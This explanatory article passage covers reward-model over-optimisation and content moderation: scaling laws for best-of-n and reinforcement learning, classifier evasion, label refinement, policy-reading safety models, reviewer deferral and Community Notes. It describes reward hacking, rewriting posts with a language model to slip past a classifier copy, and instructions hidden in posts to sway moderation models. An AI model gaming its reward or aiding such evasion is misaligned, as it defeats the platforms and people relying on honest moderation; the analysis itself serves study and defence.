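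One way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The team measured its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much the distribution of chosen answers differs from that of the original model's answers. For best-of-n sampling they used

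KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

With d = √KL, the gold score, measured from the original model's average, closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Here a describes the initial gain and b how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a / 2b, where the gain is a² / 4b. The table uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from, n | KL | d | Gold score |
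|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

The team chose the form of the curve from results up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted those up to 60,000, so they are unlikely to have just fitted a flexible formula to known data. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to raise the proxy score, gave a different curve, d(a − b·log d). This curve also rises and then falls, but the same KL divergence corresponds to less optimisation under reinforcement learning, so the two methods' distances are not comparable.

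Larger proxy models were harder to over-optimise. In the example, reducing b from 0.25 to 0.20 would move the peak from n = 147 to about 1,400 and raise it from 1.00 to 1.25. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Four passes over the same data did not help, whereas four times as much data did. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

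If the proxy's errors were independent of the gold score and both were normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising, as in the "benign" case of Majka and El-Mhamdi. Gao and his colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the optimisation produces answers unlike those in the training data. Their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want, so it covers only one source of over-optimisation.

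### What later work confirmed and corrected

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on optimising an explicit score. The study used GPT-4's judgements of which answers were better as a stand-in for the truth.

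Gao and his colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data quantity. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could achieve grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

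For the smallest proxy, trained on error-free comparisons, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A formula with log M explained 99.0%, one with √M 80.3% and one with M 57.1%. The results show strongly diminishing returns to data, but the two logarithmic fits for the smallest proxy are too close to show which formula is right.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

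gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no binding limit on K, increasing the data 500-fold, from M = 600 to M = 300,000, raises the upper limit on the gain by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. They conclude that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

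This theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy scores each answer by its average true reward given the available data, and optimising such a proxy harder can't lower the average true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a finding that a rise followed by a fall is "inevitable" for a broad class of methods such as best-of-n sampling. That finding can't apply to every proxy, because neither this idealised proxy nor one with independent normal errors produces a fall.

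### A text generator tuned against a classifier

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to write harmless text and uses a content classifier's score as the reward. The hackability theorem fits this case fairly well, because the chatbot writes texts of limited length and the probability of each word can be varied slightly. Unless the classifier's average score ranks all such variations of the chatbot exactly by how harmful their texts are, some change to the chatbot improves the score and makes its texts more harmful. The theorem doesn't show how much more harmful the texts would become or whether training would find such a change.

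The best-of-n experiments used a method similar to optimising against a content classifier, which is also a learned measure, but they tested how well answers followed general instructions. With a content classifier, actual harmlessness could plausibly rise and then fall, but the peak could be in a completely different place.

Someone who wants to spread a false rumour can also have a language model write 100 versions and post the one that scores lowest on a copy of the platform's classifier. But the post must still deceive readers, and optimising the score alone may produce a harmless text about something else, as the theorem on omitted attributes suggests. In the adaptive tests by Jian and colleagues, the rewriting system avoided this by also scoring how well the meaning was preserved, and evasion still roughly doubled. Over-optimisation therefore hinders a careless evader much more than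 one who checks that the meaning survives.

These tests are direct experimental evidence that rewriting a post can change its classifier score without a matching change in its harm. They did not measure a curve like Gao's, so applying the formula d(a − bd) to evasion remains an analogy.

### A team judged on removals or prevalence

The theorems are mainly an analogy for a team of people, because staff usually understand the purpose behind a target, have other duties and don't pursue one number to its mathematical maximum. The model of omitted attributes can still help identify what a target leaves out.

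A target for the number of removals rewards wrongful removals as much as correct ones. It also favours enforcing rules that users break often. Meta acted on roughly 100 times as much spam as hateful conduct in early 2025, so a small percentage increase in spam removals would add more to the total than doubling removals of hateful conduct. The number can also rise because users post more harmful content, even if the team's work has not improved.

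Prevalence is a better target in this respect, because it falls when the team removes harmful posts and rises when it misses them. But a team can lower it in several ways. Suppose that violating posts receive 2,000 of every 1,000,000 views:

| Response | Views counted as violating | All views | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.20% |
| The team removes posts that account for half the violating views | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.10% |
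| Reviewers adopt a narrower definition | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.10% |
| Users view another million harmless posts | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.10% |

Only the first of these changes reduces the number of times people see harmful posts. The team may achieve that reduction by lowering the threshold and removing many more innocent posts, a harm the measure leaves out. A threat that only its target reads also adds little to prevalence, because the post has so few views.

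Changes in labelling can move the prevalence figure even when no one manipulates it, as with the jump in measured nudity on Instagram. A prevalence target therefore needs labelling standards that the team being judged can't change.

### The case for limited optimisation

None of these results means that a platform should stop using imperfect measures. In the experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, and the curve is fairly flat near its peak. The best-of-n formula can be rewritten as

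R(d) = (a² / 4b) · [1 − (d / d* − 1)²]

where d* = a / 2b is the distance at the peak. Going 20% too far costs only 4% of the maximum gain, and stopping halfway still achieves 75% of it. In the numerical example, choosing the best of 6 answers brings about 74% of the gain available from choosing among 147. Cautious optimisation can therefore keep most of the benefit.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier works that discuss limiting optimisation as a safeguard. Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can locate the turning point in advance, and suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

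Changing the measure regularly can also help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps can guarantee improvement if the measure always includes the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the example of the moderation team, the company should reward finding harmful content until h and l are equal, and then stop or change the target. The guarantee holds only if the company knows which attributes matter most and the team neither wastes resources nor changes things faster than the company can react. If the team might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to stop immediately.

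For learned measures, Gao and his colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh judgements. If reinforcement learning covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model in each, the final gold score rises by

b · d · ln k

Going from one round to two brings the same gain as going from two to four, so each further round adds less. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances simply add up, but the team tested neither assumption across several rounds. The calculation also can't be extended to an unlimited number of rounds, because the formula breaks down for very short distances.

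These remedies are easier to apply inside a company than against outsiders. A platform can review a team's target every quarter and check a random sample of the team's decisions before raising the target again, but it can't limit how long an outsider with a copy of its classifier keeps rewriting a post to evade it. Retraining the classifier on newly discovered evasions may restore some of its accuracy, but the evader can then make a new copy and start again.

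## Changes to labels, thresholds and review, and what each costs

Moving a threshold reduces either wrongful removals or missed violations but increases the other, as Meta's figures after January 2025 suggest. A stricter threshold also makes more honest authors reword their posts. To reduce both errors, a platform needs better labels, a better classifier or better reviewers. It can also choose actions that do less damage when they are wrong.

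### Better labels

If people check each article instead of looking up its publisher, a true article from a poorly rated site gets the right label. This reduces over-removal and makes gaming through house style harder, because style predicts the label less well. But checking is slow, and a small set of checked articles soon becomes outdated, so article-level labels can worsen drift if the company can't afford to keep collecting them.

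Label refinement stretches a small amount of checking over many posts. Sharma and colleagues applied it to their 14,600 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, which they had first labelled by the sites the tweets linked to. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the site labels.
2. Measure how unsure the classifier is about each tweet, using the entropy −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the probability it gives to label k. The entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.20 for a 95–5 prediction.
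3. Set aside tweets with high entropy and tweets where a confident prediction contradicts the site label. Retrain on the rest, and repeat until results on 150 hand-labelled tweets stop improving.
4. Group accounts that often retweet each other into communities, and record whether each community mostly shares reliable or unreliable sites.
5. Keep a tweet's label if the classifier and the community both support it, and reverse it if both contradict it. If only one of them supports it, or if the classifier is unsure, ask a person or discard the tweet. If the community shows no clear pattern, follow a confident classifier.
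6. Train again on the corrected labels.

In the experiment, the team discarded the doubtful tweets instead of having people relabel them. Average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.722 to 0.800 on 256 separately labelled tweets. Retraining without the community information reached 0.775.

The published error rates imply that 44 of the 256 site labels were wrong. The method flagged 93 labels as doubtful, including 37 of those 44. The other 56 flagged labels were correct, and the method reversed about 5 of them. The method therefore finds most of the errors, but people checking the flagged labels would spend much of their time confirming correct ones.

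The community is also a new proxy. Suppose a member of a group that mostly shares anti-vaccine sites posts an accurate BBC report. If the classifier has learned to associate such users with misinformation, the method will relabel the post as misinformation, and a platform that trains on this label may remove similar accurate posts.

### Disagreement and random audits

A platform can have several people label each post and train the classifier on the share who call it hateful, instead of on the majority label. If three of five annotators call a post hateful, its training label is 0.6. The classifier learns to predict the share of people who would object, and the platform can send divisive posts to a reviewer. This can reduce over-removal, but if few annotators belong to the targeted group, it can also leave up abuse that only that group recognises.

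Merging categories can make disagreement look smaller. Two of Sharma and colleagues' annotators sorted 200 tweets into seven categories, and their agreement score was 0.61 out of 1. The score rose to 0.77 when the team merged the categories into two.

Random audits reveal errors that reports and appeals miss. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues audited Bluesky, a social network whose moderation service attaches labels such as "porn" or "rude" to posts (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026). Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 random posts under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the posts harmful. Bluesky's own system had 100% precision but 12% recall.

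The study's recall figures are consistent with a test on only 24 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had labelled 3, so Bluesky's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 31%. If only 0.15% of posts broke a rule, reviewers would have to read about 16,000 posts to find 24 violations.

The researchers also examined 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and judged 34.6% of them harmful. A classifier trained on Bluesky's past decisions would learn that all of these were harmless. An audit can reveal such errors, and repeated audits can reveal drift. Audits help less against gaming, because a disguise that fools a reviewer will also fool an auditor.

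### Models that apply a written policy

An ordinary classifier infers the rule from labelled posts. gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that developers can download and run themselves, instead takes a written policy and a post as input. It reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then outputs a decision. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

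OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for three tests. In the first, a model had to apply several policies to a text at once, and its answer counted only if it was right for every policy. The other two tests measure F1 scores on a moderation dataset from 2022 and on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot.

| Model | All policies right | 2022 dataset | ToxicChat |
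|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% looks low partly because the test requires a model to get every policy right. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right about each policy 86% of the time would get all five right in about 47% of cases. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't work out the accuracy for a single policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better.

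Majumdar and colleagues gave several general-purpose models Bluesky's policy and tested them on the random posts. These approximate counts follow from the published precision and recall if 24 posts were harmful:

| System | Harmful posts found | Innocent posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 15 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 31 |

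The best model's F1 score was 0.60, nearly three times Bluesky's 0.22. Gemini 3.5 found 13 more harmful posts but also flagged 13 harmless ones, and GPT-5.6 wrongly flagged almost three posts for each extra harmful post it found. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. The researchers also used their own labels as the standard, and these may differ from those of professional moderators.

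Detailed rules reduced unnecessary flags. When the team added exceptions and the scope of each violation to the bare label definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts. Training on a different set of rules increased unnecessary flags. Llama Guard 4, a safety model fine-tuned for its own list of harms, flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations, although the researchers judged none of them harmful. When given Bluesky's policy, it still flagged 4.5%, compared with 2% for the general model used as its baseline.

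### Where the proxy has moved

These models don't need a publisher's rating as a training label, so they are less likely to learn house style. But developers still use human labels. OpenAI began developing Safety Reasoner by rewarding a model for matching correct judgements by human experts. According to *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), developers also usually check a policy prompt against human labels. If those labels mark a harmless dialect as offensive, a model that makes the same mistake gets a high score.

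The wording of the policy is also an imperfect proxy for what the platform wants. Palla and colleagues tested differently worded prompts with GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 user requests for music playlists. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise one had nearly the same accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but decided some requests differently. A stylistic edit to the policy could therefore cause a user's request to be rejected. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy in a prompt can't completely govern a model's behaviour.

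Policy text also doesn't resolve the hardest part of classifying misinformation, which is determining whether a claim is true. For example, a model can't use a rule against false claims about emergencies to determine whether the reservoir in Millbrook is contaminated.

The main advantage of a policy-reading model is that a company can update it by editing the policy when the rules change. After a change like Facebook's decision to stop removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, a company with such a model could delete one line instead of relabelling an archive. Majumdar and colleagues consider it an open question how such edits affect decisions in practice. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that handles rule changes by editing a library of past cases. The paper introduces a test with 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which change labels under a new policy, but the system also needed 100,000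 labelled posts for training.

Models that classify posts by reading a written policy can be gamed in a new way, because an author can put instructions to the model in the post. OpenAI tested whether users could make gpt-oss-safeguard output a forbidden phrase. The attempts failed in 73% of cases with the larger model, compared with 78% with the model it was built from. These tests used the models as chatbots, so they don't show how often instructions in a post would cause a wrong moderation decision.

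The computing power they need also limits their use. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. It often uses small classifiers to choose which content the larger model examines, so if an author gets content past the small classifier, the larger model may never examine it.

### Sending uncertain posts to reviewers

A platform can leave easy posts to the classifier and send others to people. The usual approach is to send every post in a middle band of scores. A better rule also considers whether the reviewer is likely to do better. For a post with features x, the platform should defer to the reviewer if

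P(reviewer is right | x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | x)

The right-hand side is the probability that the classifier's top label is correct. If that probability is 60% and reviewers get such posts right 85% of the time, the platform should defer to a reviewer. If the post is in a dialect the reviewer doesn't know and the reviewer's accuracy is only 55%, the platform should not defer to that reviewer, although one who knows the dialect could help.

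This rule treats all errors as equally bad and doesn't account for reviewers' limited time. If reviewers can read only 2,000 of the 10,000 posts on which they would do better than the classifier, the platform can send them the posts with the largest expected gain. Deferral still won't catch confident mistakes, such as a score of 0.99 for a charity's post that quotes slurs.

Reviewers' accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's deferral rule therefore lets the reviewer's accuracy vary with time. One version uses a neural network that also takes the reviewer's recent results into account.

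They tested this on 24,783 tweets labelled as hateful, merely offensive or neither, in sequences of ten. Because the dataset contained no record of how annotators' accuracy changed, they simulated the reviewers:

| Simulated reviewer | Accuracy of the system, ignoring time | Accuracy with the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Gets steadily worse | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Improves, then tires | 91.14% | 92.48% |
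| Improves with practice | 93.03% | 93.90% |

The gains of about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points show that the method can exploit changes in reviewers' accuracy, but not that real moderators change in this way. The simulated reviewers were equally accurate on every tweet at a given moment, whereas real reviewers find some posts harder. The team also chose reviewer accuracy curves that crossed the classifier's own accuracy, which made it useful to switch between reviewers and the classifier.

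A separate image-labelling test replayed real annotators' answers. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points for three annotators, although the last gain could be due to chance. In the simulated version of this test, withholding feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern over time. A platform would also need records of each reviewer's mistakes, which managers could misuse to monitor staff.

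Some decisions have no agreed answer. When two researchers in Majumdar and colleagues' study each chose the better of two conflicting model decisions, their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement. More review time will not settle such cases unless the company makes the rule clearer.

### Actions milder than removal

A platform can reduce a post's reach, attach a warning or add friction, such as a screen that readers must click through. The Oversight Board argues from human rights law that a platform should restrict content only if less intrusive means, such as limiting its visibility, can't achieve the same goal. This principle doesn't measure how much harm each action causes or prevents.

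Let c be the cost of wrongly taking an action against an innocent post, and b the share of a violating post's harm that the action prevents. If an untouched violating post costs 1 and p is the probability that the post violates the rule, then

expected cost = (1 − p) · c + p · (1 − b)

Suppose a warning label has c = 0.1 and b = 0.3, reduced reach has c = 0.6 and b = 0.7, and removal has c = 4 and b = 1. The expected costs are:

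| Probability of a violation | No action | Label | Reduced reach | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 3.20 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

With these invented values, the platform should do nothing below 25%, label posts up to about 56%, reduce reach up to about 92% and remove posts above that. A click-through screen would have a low c because an innocent author loses only the readers who don't click. However, readers who do click still see the post if it is harmful.

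A mild action can cause more total harm than a severe one if a platform uses it much more often. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, a threshold of 0.1 flags 1,980 innocent posts and a threshold of 0.9 flags 20. Using the values above, labelling the 1,980 posts causes 198 units of harm, while removing the 20 causes 80.

Another problem with reduced reach is that users may not notice it. They can't appeal a restriction they don't know about, so mistakes last longer. Telling users helps correct over-removal, but it can make gaming easier because it also gives evaders feedback. The Oversight Board's standard is that a platform's rules should make clear what kinds of posts may lose visibility.

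### Notes written by users

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch on Twitter, now X. The company publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its basic scoring model predicts user u's rating of note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average level of ratings and i_u is how generous the user is. The product f_u · f_n captures viewpoint and is positive if the user and the note lean the same way. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The model learns all these values from past ratings, and users don't have to state their politics. In the basic version, X publishes a note if i_n reaches about 0.40.

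Suppose 900 raters have f_u = 1 and 100 have f_u = −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.2. Ignoring the adjustments that X makes to avoid overfitting, two notes would score as follows:

| | Approval, large group | Approval, small group | Overall approval | f_n | i_n | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Bridging note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

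This protects against a simple majority but lets a determined minority block notes. If a third of the small group, or about 3% of all raters, always voted against the bridging note, the group's approval would fall to 47% and i_n to about 0.38, so the note would stay hidden. Sharma and colleagues warned in 2022 that keeping coordinated groups from capturing Birdwatch would be Twitter's biggest challenge. In simulations by Truong and colleagues in 2025, 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

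Published notes seem to be accurate on at least some subjects. Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines for a 2024 article in the medical journal JAMA and found about 97% entirely accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90% of notes submitted on X were never published, and that publication took about two weeks on average that year. Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note reduced a post's reposts after it appeared by 46%, but total reposts by only 12%, because much of the sharing had already happened.

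Whether a note is published depends on agreement between people with different viewpoints, which is another proxy for truth. An accurate note can stay hidden because one side dislikes it, and a false one can be published if both sides believe it. If engineers used publication as a training label, they would label many false posts as harmless because no note about them had been published. People could also game the system by rating uncontroversial notes the way the other side does, then using that reputation to support a partisan note.

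### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Gaming | Drift | Over-removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Reduces it | Needs regular adjustment | Worsens it |
| Article-level labels | Make restyling less effective | Worse if labels get old | Reduce it |
| Label refinement | Untested | Speeds up labels for new topics | Mixed, since the community is a new proxy |
| Keeping disagreement | Little effect | May reveal changing meanings | Can reduce it for disputed posts |
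| Random audits | Miss disguises that fool people | Detect it | Measure it |
| Policy-reading models | Open to instructions hidden in posts | Adapt quickly to new rules, not to new facts | Varies widely by model |
| Human review | Helps if the post reaches a reviewer | Reviewers' accuracy changes too | Reduces it, except for confident errors |
| Milder actions | Less reason to evade | No effect on accuracy | Less harm per error, but possibly more errors |
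| Community Notes | Open to coordinated rating | Often too slow for new claims | Avoid removal, but notes can be wrong |
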